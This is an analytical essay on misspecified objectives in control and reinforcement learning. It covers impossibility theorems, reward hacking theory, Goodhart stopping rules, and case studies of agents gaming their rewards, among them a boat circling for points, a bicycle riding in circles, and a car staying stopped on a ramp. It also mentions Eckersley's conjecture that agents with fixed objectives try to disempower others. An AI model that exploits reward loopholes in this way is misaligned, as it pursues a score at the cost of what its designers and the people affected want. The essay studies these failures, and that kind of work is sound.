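Moral dilemmas, in which every option is wrong, are harder to express as a reward. A finite Markov decision process always has an optimal policy, so a reward can't mark every option as wrong. It can penalize them all, but a person who had no innocent option may still owe an apology, and the best available score doesn't reflect that.

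A case that Joe Horton published in 2017 shows how moral verdicts can fail to fit any ranking. Two children are about to be crushed, and a bystander can save one or both, but she would lose both arms either way. Many people think that she may do nothing, but that it would be wrong to save only one child when she could save both. If she could reach only one child, she would be free to save that child or do nothing. In a ranking, "save one" would then be as good as "do nothing", and "do nothing" would be as good as "save both". "Save one" would therefore be as good as "save both", which contradicts the verdict that saving only one is wrong.

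A designer can handle Horton's case by recording in the state whether the second child is within reach. Taken to its limit, this approach makes the reward just a list of the theory's verdicts, like the +1 and −1 scheme. Dreier and Portmore may be right that such a list nearly always exists, but it gives an engineer little help, because somebody must already know the verdict in every state to write it.

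A reward also needs more than a ranking of outcomes, since it must add up across people and gambles. Hooker and Kim illustrate this with a system by Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson that scores duties as numbers. When a patient refuses a medicine of small benefit, the benefit can count as 1 and a violation of her autonomy as −2, so the system respects the refusal. But a company might be able to please 10,000 shareholders by giving false testimony that sends an innocent manager to prison. If each shareholder's gain counts as 1, the violation would have to count as −10,001 to forbid this, although what happens to the manager is the same however many people gain. No fixed weight works for every number of shareholders. A consequentialiser can rank the false testimony as worse than telling the truth however many people gain, but such a strict ranking breaks continuity.

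### Eckersley's impossibility argument

Some principles can't all hold together under any ranking, however rich the state. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, applies theorems from population ethics, the study of how to compare populations that differ in size and welfare. The simplest, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, uses four conditions. With invented welfare levels, on which 100 is an excellent life and 1 to 3 are lives barely worth living, it runs as follows:

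1. Start with a population H in which everyone is at 100. Raising them all to 101 and adding many people at 1 doesn't make things worse, since everybody gains or has a life worth living.
2. If the added group is large enough, an equal population of the same total size at 2 is at least as good, because it removes a great inequality.
3. The same number of people at 3 is better still, since everyone is better off.
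4. Yet some population of excellent lives is at least as good as any population of lives barely worth living. Let H be that population. It is then at least as good as the one at 3.

By steps 1 to 3, the population in step 3 is better than H, which contradicts step 4. Any objective function that ranks all populations, including one learned from people, must therefore violate at least one of the conditions.

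Eckersley concludes that systems making high-stakes decisions about lives should leave some comparisons uncertain. One option is to use a partial order, in which some pairs are incomparable. At least two comparisons in the cycle must then be uncertain, because if only one were, the others would settle it by transitivity. The other option is to give each comparison a probability. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the n comparisons in a cycle, so the probabilities of violation add up to at least 1, and the largest is at least 1/n, or 25 per cent for the four steps above.

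The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't fully support the paper's subtitle, "why your AGI should not have a utility function". The theorem concerns choices that affect who will exist, and few controllers make those. Eckersley thinks trolley problems for cars have received disproportionate attention, and focuses instead on weapons and systems that allocate medical resources. The result also applies to people. A hospital board that ranked all populations would violate one of the conditions too, and some philosophers willingly give one up, for instance by accepting that enough lives barely worth living can outweigh a smaller number of excellent ones. Eckersley answers that it would be irresponsible to build such a choice into a machine while people disagree about it. That is a good argument for caution, but it is a political argument that doesn't follow from the theorem.

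Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents whose objectives are certain and open-ended will nearly always try to disempower others, and that agents with uncertain objectives mostly won't. The paper proves neither claim.

A controller with an uncertain objective must still choose its next action. Eckersley's suggestions include doing nothing, asking a person, choosing at random and searching for a clearly better option, though he admits that none is ideal. For a system that allocates intensive-care beds, doing nothing leaves a bed empty, so it is also a decision about who gets treatment.

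## Why optimising a wrong objective gives bad control

Designers can often use optimal control theory to prove that a controller minimises its objective function. This guarantees good behaviour only if the function ranks plans in the order the designers want, which a proof about the controller cannot establish.

### What a proof of optimality certifies

The standard example of an optimal controller is the linear-quadratic regulator, or LQR. It applies when the next state is a linear function of the present state and input, and the cost is a sum of squares. Take a car that follows another. Let x be the actual gap minus the desired gap, and let u be the change that the controller makes to the gap in one step:

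x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k)

J = Σ [q·x(k)² + r·u(k)²], summed over all future steps

The weight q penalises a wrong gap and r penalises abrupt corrections. The optimal input is always u = −K·x, so the car removes a fixed share K of the error at each step. That share depends only on the ratio of the weights:

q/r = K²/(1 − K), with K between 0 and 1

Equal weights give K = 0.62, and no other controller has a lower total cost. But the proof holds for any desired gap. If somebody enters 5 m for driving at 100 km/h, a distance the car covers in 0.18 seconds, the LQR minimises the total cost by tailgating.

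In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Rudolf Kalman (1964) asked which costs make a given control law optimal. He answered this completely for a linear machine with a single input, a linear control law, measurable states and quadratic costs, with everything constant over time. By the formula above, removing 10 per cent of the car's error per step is optimal for q/r = 0.011, and removing 90 per cent is optimal for q/r = 8.1. A controller can therefore be provably optimal and still make the car sluggish or jerky.

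The proof does rule out some behaviour. With K = 1.5, the car overshoots at every step by half the error. It still settles at the desired gap, but no positive weights make this the best way to get there. Kreindler and Jameson (1972) showed that even this restriction disappears if the cost may also contain products of the state and the input. Every linear system whose input depends only on its present state is then optimal for some quadratic cost. In the example, this cost works for any K at all:

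J = Σ (u(k) + K·x(k))²

The objective is zero if the car follows the law u = −K·x and positive otherwise. With K = −0.2, the controller that is optimal for this objective makes the error 20 per cent larger at every step, so a gap that starts slightly too short shrinks until the cars collide.

This cost only restates the control law, much as a reward of +1 for each approved action restates a list of moral verdicts. A proof of optimality should therefore persuade only people who already accept the cost. If nearly any controller is optimal for some cost, then using Bontempi's Ethics2vec to find weights that fit a car's driving also gives only weak evidence that the car's designers chose those weights.

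### The omitted variable

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has warned that an optimiser often pushes variables to extreme values when its objective omits them. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out conditions under which this is certain to do harm.

Suppose the owner of a delivery robot cares about punctuality, a, and the comfort of the people it passes, b. The true value is ln a + ln b, so each further unit of either is worth less than the one before. Both draw on a shared budget, a + b ≤ 10, and b cannot fall below 0.01. The robot's objective contains only a. It starts at a = b = 2, and we assume it uses up the spare budget before it reduces b.

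| Stage | a | b | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 1.39 |
| No spare budget left | 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| Half of b gone | 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| Back to the starting value | 9.58 | 0.42 | 1.39 |
| Highest possible a | 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

In the first stage, the proxy and the true value rise together, so a test that ended there would make the objective look sound. After that, every increase in a reduces b. At a = 8 and b = 2, increasing a adds 1/8 per unit to the true value, while the matching loss of b subtracts 1/2 per unit. The proxy makes about 95 per cent of its total gain before the owner is worse off than at the start. The best available outcome is a = b = 5, with a true value of 3.22.

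Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem covers any number of attributes. It assumes that:

- The true utility is continuous and increases with every attribute.
- A single continuous limit applies to all the attributes, and raising any of them uses up some of it.
- The proxy is continuous, increases with every attribute it contains and leaves out at least one.
- The robot continues until the proxy reaches or approaches its highest possible value.
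- For any level of utility, the possible states that are at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.

Under these conditions, the robot eventually pushes utility below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. (The theorem formally needs a utility that is defined everywhere, while logarithms need positive numbers, but the argument is the same.) Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove, conversely, that if the last condition fails, there is some incomplete proxy for which this unbounded loss is not guaranteed.

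This result depends heavily on the proviso about how far an attribute can fall. If b could not drop below 1, the robot would stop at 2.20, and the owner would still be better off than before. The result also depends on diminishing returns. If the true value were a + b, trading one attribute for the other would not reduce it.

The shared limit is the assumption most open to dispute, because it means that the robot can always get more of the proxy by giving up some of an omitted attribute. That is plausible for road space, time and attention. A car can save seconds by passing closer to a cyclist, so it will do that if the objective leaves out the cyclist's comfort. But frightening people on the pavement saves no time, so a car whose objective leaves out their fright won't necessarily frighten them.

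Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the problem disappears if the robot keeps every omitted attribute constant. In the example, it would stop at a = 8 and b = 2. They concede that this is hard when the omitted attributes are numerous and unknown, since a designer who could list them could have included them in the objective.

### Effects beyond the horizon

A model predictive controller can go wrong even if its objective contains every relevant variable, because the objective counts their values only up to the planning horizon. Suppose a car plans two seconds ahead, can brake at 8 m/s² and has no cost on its final state. At a speed of v metres per second, the plan covers 2v metres of road, while stopping takes v²/16 metres. Above 32 m/s (115 km/h), the car needs more road to stop than its plan covers.

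At 35 m/s, the plan covers 70 m, but the car needs 76.6 m to stop. A stationary lorry 80 m ahead has no effect on the plan, even if the sensors have already detected it. When the lorry comes within 70 m, the car brakes fully but still hits it at about 10 m/s. This happens even though the objective penalises collisions heavily and the controller minimises that objective correctly at each step.

Engineers can prevent this crash by requiring every plan to end in a state from which the car can still stop, because they know about stopping distances. This requirement doesn't prevent a traffic jam that forms behind the car a minute after it merges. To prevent that, someone would have to think of the jam and find a quantity within the planning horizon that predicts it. Reinforcement learning has a similar but less strict limit, because the discount factor shrinks distant rewards.

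### Errors in the model

A different danger of planning far ahead is that an optimiser selects plans partly because its model underestimates their cost. Suppose a planner compares 100 plans that each have a true cost of 10, and its predictions contain random errors with a standard deviation of 1. It picks the plan with the lowest prediction, which will be about 7.5 on average, although the true cost is still 10. With 10,000 plans, the lowest prediction averages about 6.1, so a more thorough search makes the forecast for the chosen plan less accurate.

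The damage is greater when the plans actually differ. Suppose the model assumes dry asphalt, with braking at 8 m/s², on a stretch covered in wet leaves that allow only 4 m/s². From 15 m/s, the planner calculates a stopping distance of 14.1 m, but the car needs 28.1 m. The planner therefore gives a high score to driving fast and braking late on the leaves. If the model had underestimated the grip instead, the car would have slowed down too early and lost a few seconds. Because the planner chooses the plan with the best predicted score, it tends to select plans that the model overrates and avoid those it underrates.

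*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines a model as exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the real environment ranks them the other way round. If policies may change over time, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the real environment does or one of the two rankings ties all policies. The paper extends this result to other large sets of policies. It also proves that a planner can avoid a relaxed form of exploitation by staying within a safe horizon.

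Replanning helps because the car measures its speed again after each step and soon detects the leaves. Whether it does so in time depends on how much room is left. A longer horizon would have brought the lorry into the plan sooner, but it also gives errors in the model more steps to accumulate.

### When a proxy can be hacked

The definition of an exploitable model follows an earlier one for rewards. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a proxy and a true reward as hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, improving the proxy can never reduce the true reward.

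*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room has a true value of 1. A proxy reward is hackable if it ever ranks a worse set of clean rooms above a better one. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen never does this, so it is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic higher than a clean bedroom and kitchen.

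The safe proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time and otherwise cleans nothing, which earns a true reward of 0.5 and a proxy reward of 0.5. Another policy always cleans the kitchen, which earns a true reward of 1 but a proxy reward of 0, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens generally. Suppose the available policies include an open set, meaning that for some policy, every small change to its action probabilities gives another available policy. A proxy is then unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is trivial. This is because a policy's value is linear in its visit counts μ(s, a), which record how often it takes each action in each state. If two linear functions rise in different directions, some small change raises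 one and lowers the other.

The theorem assumes a finite Markov decision process and Markov rewards. It still applies if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, because these also contain an open set. For a finite list of policies, an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward always exists unless the policies' visit counts all lie on a single line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds this exception.

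Hackability is of limited use to a designer because almost every proxy is hackable, so the label doesn't separate good proxies from bad ones. It also covers harmless disagreements between the proxy and the true reward. Skalse and colleagues remark that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change in the process. A policy that did so would have a low proxy reward and a high true one, and its existence alone would make the proxy hackable. As *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, we can't tell from hackability whether the trained policy does good or harm.

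### Goodhart's law and stopping early

A designer wants to know how far training can go before the true reward falls. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains why this happens in Markov decision processes.

The visit counts of all possible policies form a solid with flat sides, and each reward corresponds to a direction in that space. Training on a proxy reward moves the policy in the proxy's direction until it reaches a side. The policy then slides along that side in a new direction, which may lower the true reward.

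A square is enough to show the effect. Let x and y be two visit counts between 0 and 1, let the true reward be x + y, and let the proxy be x − 0.5y. The angle between the two directions is about 72 degrees. Training starts at (0.2, 0.9):

| Point | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start: (0.2, 0.9) | −0.25 | 1.1 |
| Reaches the side: (1, 0.5) | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Slides to the corner: (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |

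Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for when to stop training. The designer supplies an upper bound θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training ends when the gain in the proxy per unit of distance moved, divided by the length of the proxy's vector, falls below sin θ. Along the side of the square, this ratio is 0.5/1.118, or 0.45. If θ is 72 degrees, the threshold is 0.95, so training stops at the side, where the true reward is 1.5. If the designer wrongly believes the angle is at most 20 degrees, the threshold is 0.34, and training continues to the corner.

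In experiments on small artificial environments with randomly drawn rewards, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of cases. Engineers don't choose proxies at random, so this figure is a poor guide to how often a real one fails. The stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It loses this much because it has to stop as soon as any true reward within the angle θ could fall, even if most of them would still rise. Karwowski and colleagues also found that Goodhart's law was less severe for short-sighted learners, so a short horizon, which was dangerous in the case of the lorry, can also limit what a controller does with a bad reward.

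Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, make a broader argument for limiting optimisation. They consider fixed objectives that score only outcomes, and give conditions under which a sufficiently capable system produces a catastrophe unless its designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Random or simple behaviour is safe under the same conditions, so the danger comes from competence. Limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount can even produce valuable results. In the settings they have in mind, nearly all the outcomes the system could bring about are worthless to people. This is a reasonable description of a machine that could rearrange the world, but much less so of a car that can only brake, accelerate and steer.

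### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

The angle between two reward functions is hard to estimate when nobody can write one of them down. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start instead from ordinary behaviour, which they call the base policy. They define the correlation r between a proxy and the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. In traffic with human drivers, for example, higher average speed correlates with shorter journeys. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

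They prove a lower bound on the improvement. With each reward measured in standard deviations under the base policy,

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r)·[gain in proxy − √((1 − r²)·χ²)]

Here χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy's visit counts have moved from those of the base policy. Suppose r = 0.8. A policy that gains 0.9 on the proxy with χ² = 1 is guaranteed to gain at least 0.375 in true reward. If it gains 1.7 with χ² = 9, the bound is −0.125, so it is no longer guaranteed to improve the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the base policy's visit counts.

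Penalising changes in the actions alone, a common method, can fail because small changes add up. A controller that gives a diabetic patient slightly too little insulin at every step differs little from the base policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. These are median true rewards from three simulations, where higher (less negative) is better:

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) |
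|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, with penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| Proxy, with penalty on visit counts | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The penalty on visit counts prevented hacking in all three, though in the pandemic simulation it achieved little of the possible improvement. The table shows the best penalty strength for each method, and picking it requires the true reward, which a designer wouldn't have.

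The theorem assumes that the new policy visits only states and actions that the base policy visits at least occasionally. Applying it also requires the value of the correlation r, which is very hard to measure when harms are rare. Suppose the proxy is comfort, with a variance of 1, and the true reward is comfort minus 1,000 for each injury. If injuries occur independently of comfort, once in a million steps, they add 1 to the variance of the true reward, and the real correlation is 0.71. But a record of 100,000 steps has a 90 per cent chance of containing no injury. If it contains none, the measured correlation is exactly 1, and the formula sets the penalty to zero.

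*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against a set of sufficiently correlated proxies instead of a single one. This should make the policy less dependent on the quirks of one formula, but the designer still has to decide how much correlation is sufficient.

### Perrier's case for control theory

In the position paper *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) argues that formal optimal control should be central to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. Perrier says that much alignment research consists of observations about particular models that are hard to generalise, and that the field lacks a shared map of where different safeguards act and how they affect one another. To provide such a map, Perrier proposes an "Alignment Control Stack" of ten layers, which runs from hardware through training and behaviour to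 society.

Perrier grants that it is notoriously difficult to define an objective that captures human intent, and that models exploit the loopholes. Perrier argues that control theory can provide "a more rigorous framework for objective design" because it models systems precisely and handles constraints and uncertainty in the cost function.

Perrier's toy example treats the training of a language model as a control problem. The state is the model's parameters, the input is each training update, and the output is a noisy score, such as a rating of how toxic the text is. The aim is to keep the score near a target set by policy, and Perrier uses an LQR to regulate the parameters. If the equations hold, the LQR minimises its objective function. But nothing in the method checks whether the score measures the harm that toxic text does, or whether the target is right. The target is taken as given,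 like the 5 m gap in the car example.

The claim therefore holds for the form of an objective and the methods used with it. Robust control, which Perrier recommends, is designed for models with bounded errors, so it applies directly to the wet leaves. Constraints on the final state deal with the lorry. Writing the objective down precisely also lets other people see what it leaves out and challenge it.

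Modelling uncertainty in the cost comes closest to addressing whether the cost is correct. A designer can give the controller several candidate costs and ask for a plan that performs acceptably under all of them. But someone has to supply the candidates, just as someone has to supply the angle θ or the correlation r. If every candidate omits the comfort of passers-by, the delivery robot will still sacrifice it to lower its cost.

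Perrier's stack allows for objectives that turn out to be wrong. When people discover a misaligned objective at one of the upper layers, they have to correct it through changes lower down, for example in the training data. This is feedback applied to the objective itself, and it seems to be the most useful idea control theory offers here. Like any feedback loop, it depends on a measurement, in this case of something the objective leaves out.

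## Failures of learned controllers with misspecified rewards

A designer can find out what a reward function leaves out by training a controller on it and then scoring the controller on a separate measure, such as whether the car arrived. If that score is poor, either the function rewards the bad behaviour, or it rewards good behaviour that training never found. The designer sees the same result in both cases, such as a car that keeps crashing.

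To tell a misspecified reward from inadequate training, the designer can compare the total reward for what the controller did with the total for what it was supposed to do. If the bad behaviour has the higher total, the reward is at fault and better training won't help. If the intended behaviour has the higher total, the reward ranks these two behaviours correctly and the training fell short.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

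A learner rewarded only at the goal may never reach it by chance, and then it has nothing to learn from. Trainers therefore add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) list examples from the early 1990s, including a robot that learned to press keys on a keyboard and a group of robots that learned to forage.

In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm used shaping to teach a simulated bicycle to ride to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It learned to circle its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

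Suppose the bicycle earns 1 for every metre it moves closer to the goal, loses nothing for moving away, and starts 1,000 m from the goal (both numbers are invented). Riding in a circle with a radius of 30 m takes it 60 m closer and then 60 m further away, so each lap earns 60. After 17 laps it has earned 1,020, more than the 1,000 for riding straight to the goal, and it can keep circling. The fault therefore lies in the reward. Circling was also easy to learn, because circles of a certain size are very stable on a bicycle.

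Charging 1 for each metre in the wrong direction would fix this, since every lap would then total zero. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the general rule. The designer chooses a potential Φ, which is a number for every state, such as minus the distance to the goal. For each step from state s to state s′, the learner receives an extra

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

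where γ is the discount factor. Over a run of T steps, the discounted extras add up to

γ^T·Φ(s(T)) − Φ(s(0))

because everything in between cancels. If the run never ends, γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the first term shrinks to nothing. What remains depends only on the starting state, so it is the same for every policy and can't change which one is best. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves a converse. Any other added reward may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

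Shaping rewards can look wrong at individual steps even when their discounted total is right. With γ = 0.99, a bicycle that stands still 100 m from the goal receives 100 − 99 = 1 at every step, apparently for doing nothing. But if it stands still forever, the discounted total is 100, the same as it would get from shaping by riding to the goal and staying there.

Wiewiora explains in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial value estimates already include the potential. The potential therefore serves as a first guess about which states are promising.

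Potential-based shaping is designed to leave the optimal behavior unchanged, so it also preserves any mistake in the basic reward, such as too small a penalty for a collision. Runs that end need extra care, because the term for the final state disappears only if the run continues forever. If the potential is minus the distance to the destination in meters, with no discounting, a car that crashes halfway along a 1 km route and ends the run still receives 500 points for its progress. To keep the optimal behavior unchanged, the designer has to give every ending the same potential, and the basic reward then has to provide the whole deterrent against crashing.

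### The boat race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known failure of this kind. Most people think the aim of the video game CoastRunners is to finish a boat race quickly, preferably ahead of the others. The game awards points only for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the aim and used the game in an internal benchmark.

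The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. It also scored more than is possible by completing the course normally, so the training had succeeded in raising the score, and the fault lay in the reward.

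DeepMind (2020) treats the boat's targets as a shaping reward that is not derived from a potential. It attributes such behaviour to the task specification rather than to a flaw in the learning algorithm. Deriving the reward from a potential Φ would have prevented the behaviour. If Φ counts the targets that are down, it falls when they reappear, so the boat loses the points it gained on each lap.

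Potentials need a state that the machine can measure, and a real robot may not have one. In a 2004 experiment, a Lego Mindstorms robot was rewarded for staying on a marked path. It could move forward, left or right, and the researchers expected it to follow the path. Instead, it alternated its movements to zigzag backwards, and went to and fro over the first straight stretch. Rewarding its position on the path would have solved the problem, but its sensors were too limited to measure that. The researchers added a reward for choosing to move forward, which is another reward for behavior.

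### Eight checks on published driving rewards

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, looked for the same faults in 19 research papers that used reinforcement learning for automated driving. They picked ten for close study and obtained missing details from the researchers. They applied eight checks: failing any of the first four means the reward is flawed, while failing any of the last four is a warning.

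1. Unsafe shaping: does the reward pay for a way of driving instead of for results? In 13 of the 19 papers it did, for example by rewarding a car for overtaking or for steering straight.
2. Order of preference: does the reward rank two trips the way everybody would? Knox and colleagues could test nine rewards, and seven failed.
3. Risk tolerance: how many crashes does the reward accept before it favours leaving the car parked? All nine accepted far too many.
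4. Loopholes: does the trained car have a bad habit that the reward encourages? They saw nothing catastrophic, though one racing car kept to the centre of the track at the expense of a better line.
5. Missing outcomes: a reward for progress that omits comfort, for instance, permits violent braking.
6. Outcomes counted twice: a penalty for collisions and a penalty for repair costs both cover damage to the car.
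7. Trial and error: did the designers adjust the reward until the learning went well? All eight teams that described their process had done so.
8. Incomplete description: only one of the ten papers fully stated the reward, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end a run.

The first check depends on telling apart two kinds of penalty that are easy to confuse. A penalty for changing lanes usually encourages steady driving, but it also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. A penalty for fuel use can also conflict with safety, because it discourages accelerating out of danger. The difference, according to Knox and colleagues, is that people really want to save fuel. If fuel is weighted correctly, a trade between fuel and safety can be worth making, whereas an optimiser can increase its reward by avoiding lane changes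 while every outcome people care about gets worse.

For the second check, they compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. These are the totals for five of the nine rewards, along with the total for arriving safely:

| Task | Crashes halfway | Stays parked | Arrives safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving among pedestrians | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
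| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Driving in the CARLA simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Highway driving | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |

(For the first crash, the paper's appendix prints −515.71, which omits the effect of impact speed. The value here follows from the stated formula and agrees with the paper's final result.)

In the last three rows, a drive that is certain to end in a crash scores higher than staying parked. The roundabout reward, for example, subtracts 10 for a collision but adds up to 5 for speed every tenth of a second, so the car can make up for the collision penalty in about 0.2 seconds of driving.

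### The crash rate at which driving pays

The third check catches the two rewards that passed the second. It asks how many safe trips, n, must accompany one crash before driving is exactly as good as parking:

n = (parked − crash) / (safe − parked)

At the intersection, n is (−1 + 10.1)/(0.8 + 1), or about 5, so crossing scores better than waiting if fewer than about one attempt in six ends in a collision. Among pedestrians, n is about 25. Those trips are only 40 m long, so driving scores better than not driving if the car covers more than 1.02 km per collision, which was the strictest threshold of the nine.

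For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far American drivers travel between police-recorded collisions. None of the rewards required a car to be safer than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver. Even under the strictest reward, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as that driver and still be acceptable.

Suppose a car earns 1 for every metre it drives, loses 100 for every crash, and earns nothing while parked. If it averages D metres between crashes, it earns an average of D − 100 per crash. Driving therefore earns more than parking whenever D is above 100, because the seemingly severe penalty cancels the reward for only 100 metres of driving.

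The drunk teenager in the comparison drives roughly 2,000 km per collision, and matching even that standard would take a collision penalty of about 2 million. Knox and colleagues estimated this distance by assuming that drinking multiplies the risk of a collision by 37. Matching a sober teenager would therefore take a penalty of about 75 million, which is in the range where Gerdes and Thornton warned of erratic control.

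One argument for a low crash penalty is that a beginner crashes constantly, and under a realistic penalty it may correctly learn that driving is too dangerous at its skill level and never move again. Knox and colleagues answer that this is a problem with training, so the designer should not solve it by changing what counts as good driving. They suggest starting from a better policy, or raising the penalty gradually to its true value as the car improves. That seems right, though they did not test it.

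These figures are limited evidence about driving on real roads. Under all five rewards in the table, arriving safely scores best, so a car that could always avoid crashing without losing time would do so. The low crash penalty matters when driving safely slows the car, as in fog or at a blind junction. The papers behind the figures describe simulations, one of them a racing game, and Knox and colleagues had to assume details such as route length to calculate the totals. The papers appeared between 2017 and 2020, so they are poor evidence of the rewards companies use now.

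The checks also don't explain why the trained cars in those papers crashed. Only three of the eight closely studied papers with reward shaping reported the total reward that the trained cars earned. Without that total, a reader can't tell whether a car crashed because its reward penalized crashes too little or because it had learned badly.

### What a better driving reward would need

Knox and colleagues also tried to write parts of a better reward and soon ran into difficulties. For example, if the reward for progress is the fraction of the route completed, a taxi that always stops halfway gets the same average reward as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest in advance. Knox and colleagues would prefer the second taxi. The value of getting halfway also depends on the purpose of the trip, since a passenger may be going to a pharmacy for urgent medicine or for a snack.

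Obeying the law is no easier to express in a reward function, because penalties include fines, lost hours and sometimes prison. One suggestion is to convert everything to money. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, a figure derived from small reductions in the risk of death. If a kilometre of travel were worth $1 to everyone concerned, and deaths were the only cost, the benefits of driving would outweigh the costs as long as it killed fewer than one person per 11.6 million km. Using money makes the trade-offs explicit, which is an improvement on assigning 100 points per crash, but people who dispute the price of a life will also dispute the reward.

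### Larger networks and sudden shifts

A misspecified reward can be harmless if the controller is too weak to exploit it. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this by training controllers of different sizes on deliberately misspecified rewards. They used four simulators: a road network with some automated cars; a pandemic in a city modelled on Austin, Texas; a patient with type 1 diabetes; and the Atari game Riverraid. They varied the neural networks' parameter counts by factors of 100 to 10,000 and scored every controller on both the faulty reward and the true one.

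The rewards had three kinds of faults. Some had the right terms but the wrong weights, some used the wrong quantity to represent a concept, and one measured the right quantity over too small an area.

| Task | Fault in the reward | True reward fell | Sudden shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty on acceleration too low | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty on lane changes too low | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
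| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Weight on health too low | No | No |
| Pandemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Weight on smooth movement too low | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Glucose | Medical risk instead of cost to the patient | Yes | No |

In the third row, the clearest case, cars were joining a highway from a ramp. The designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks let the automated car merge, which slowed the others slightly. Networks above a certain size kept the car stopped on the ramp.

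Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are 20 cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If the car merges, all 21 drive at 27 m/s. If it never merges, 20 cars drive at 30 m/s and one stands still, for an average of 28.6 m/s. The second plan scores higher, even though the passenger in the stopped car never gets home. The reward is at fault, and the smaller networks behaved well only because they were worse at maximising it.

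Pan and colleagues call such shifts phase transitions. A designer who tested only the smaller networks would have had little warning of them. Other forms of capability mattered besides network size. In the traffic simulation, a car that could control its acceleration more finely earned about the same faulty reward but less true reward. In Riverraid, longer training on the reward that gave too little weight to smooth movement eventually lowered the true reward, although using larger networks had not.

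In most cases, the faulty and true rewards were strongly correlated, but the controllers still exploited the difference. The correlation was lower after training than near the start, so a designer who checks it on an untrained controller will overestimate it. This makes the correlation-based guarantee that Laidlaw and colleagues later proved harder to apply in practice.

How bad some of these failures are depends on whether the reader accepts the true reward. In the pandemic simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions early, before hospitals filled, and kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because early restrictions are unpopular, but a public health official might consider it the better policy.

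In the similar diabetes case, the controller lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin to do so. At $1,350 for an emergency room visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, one avoided visit pays for about 4,200 units, and the larger network's treatment cost more than it saved. That is a real failure for a patient who can't afford the insulin, but the "faulty" reward may be closer to what a patient with good insurance wants. These experiments reliably show that the choice between two plausible rewards can matter more as controllers improve, but Pan and colleagues chose which reward to call "true".

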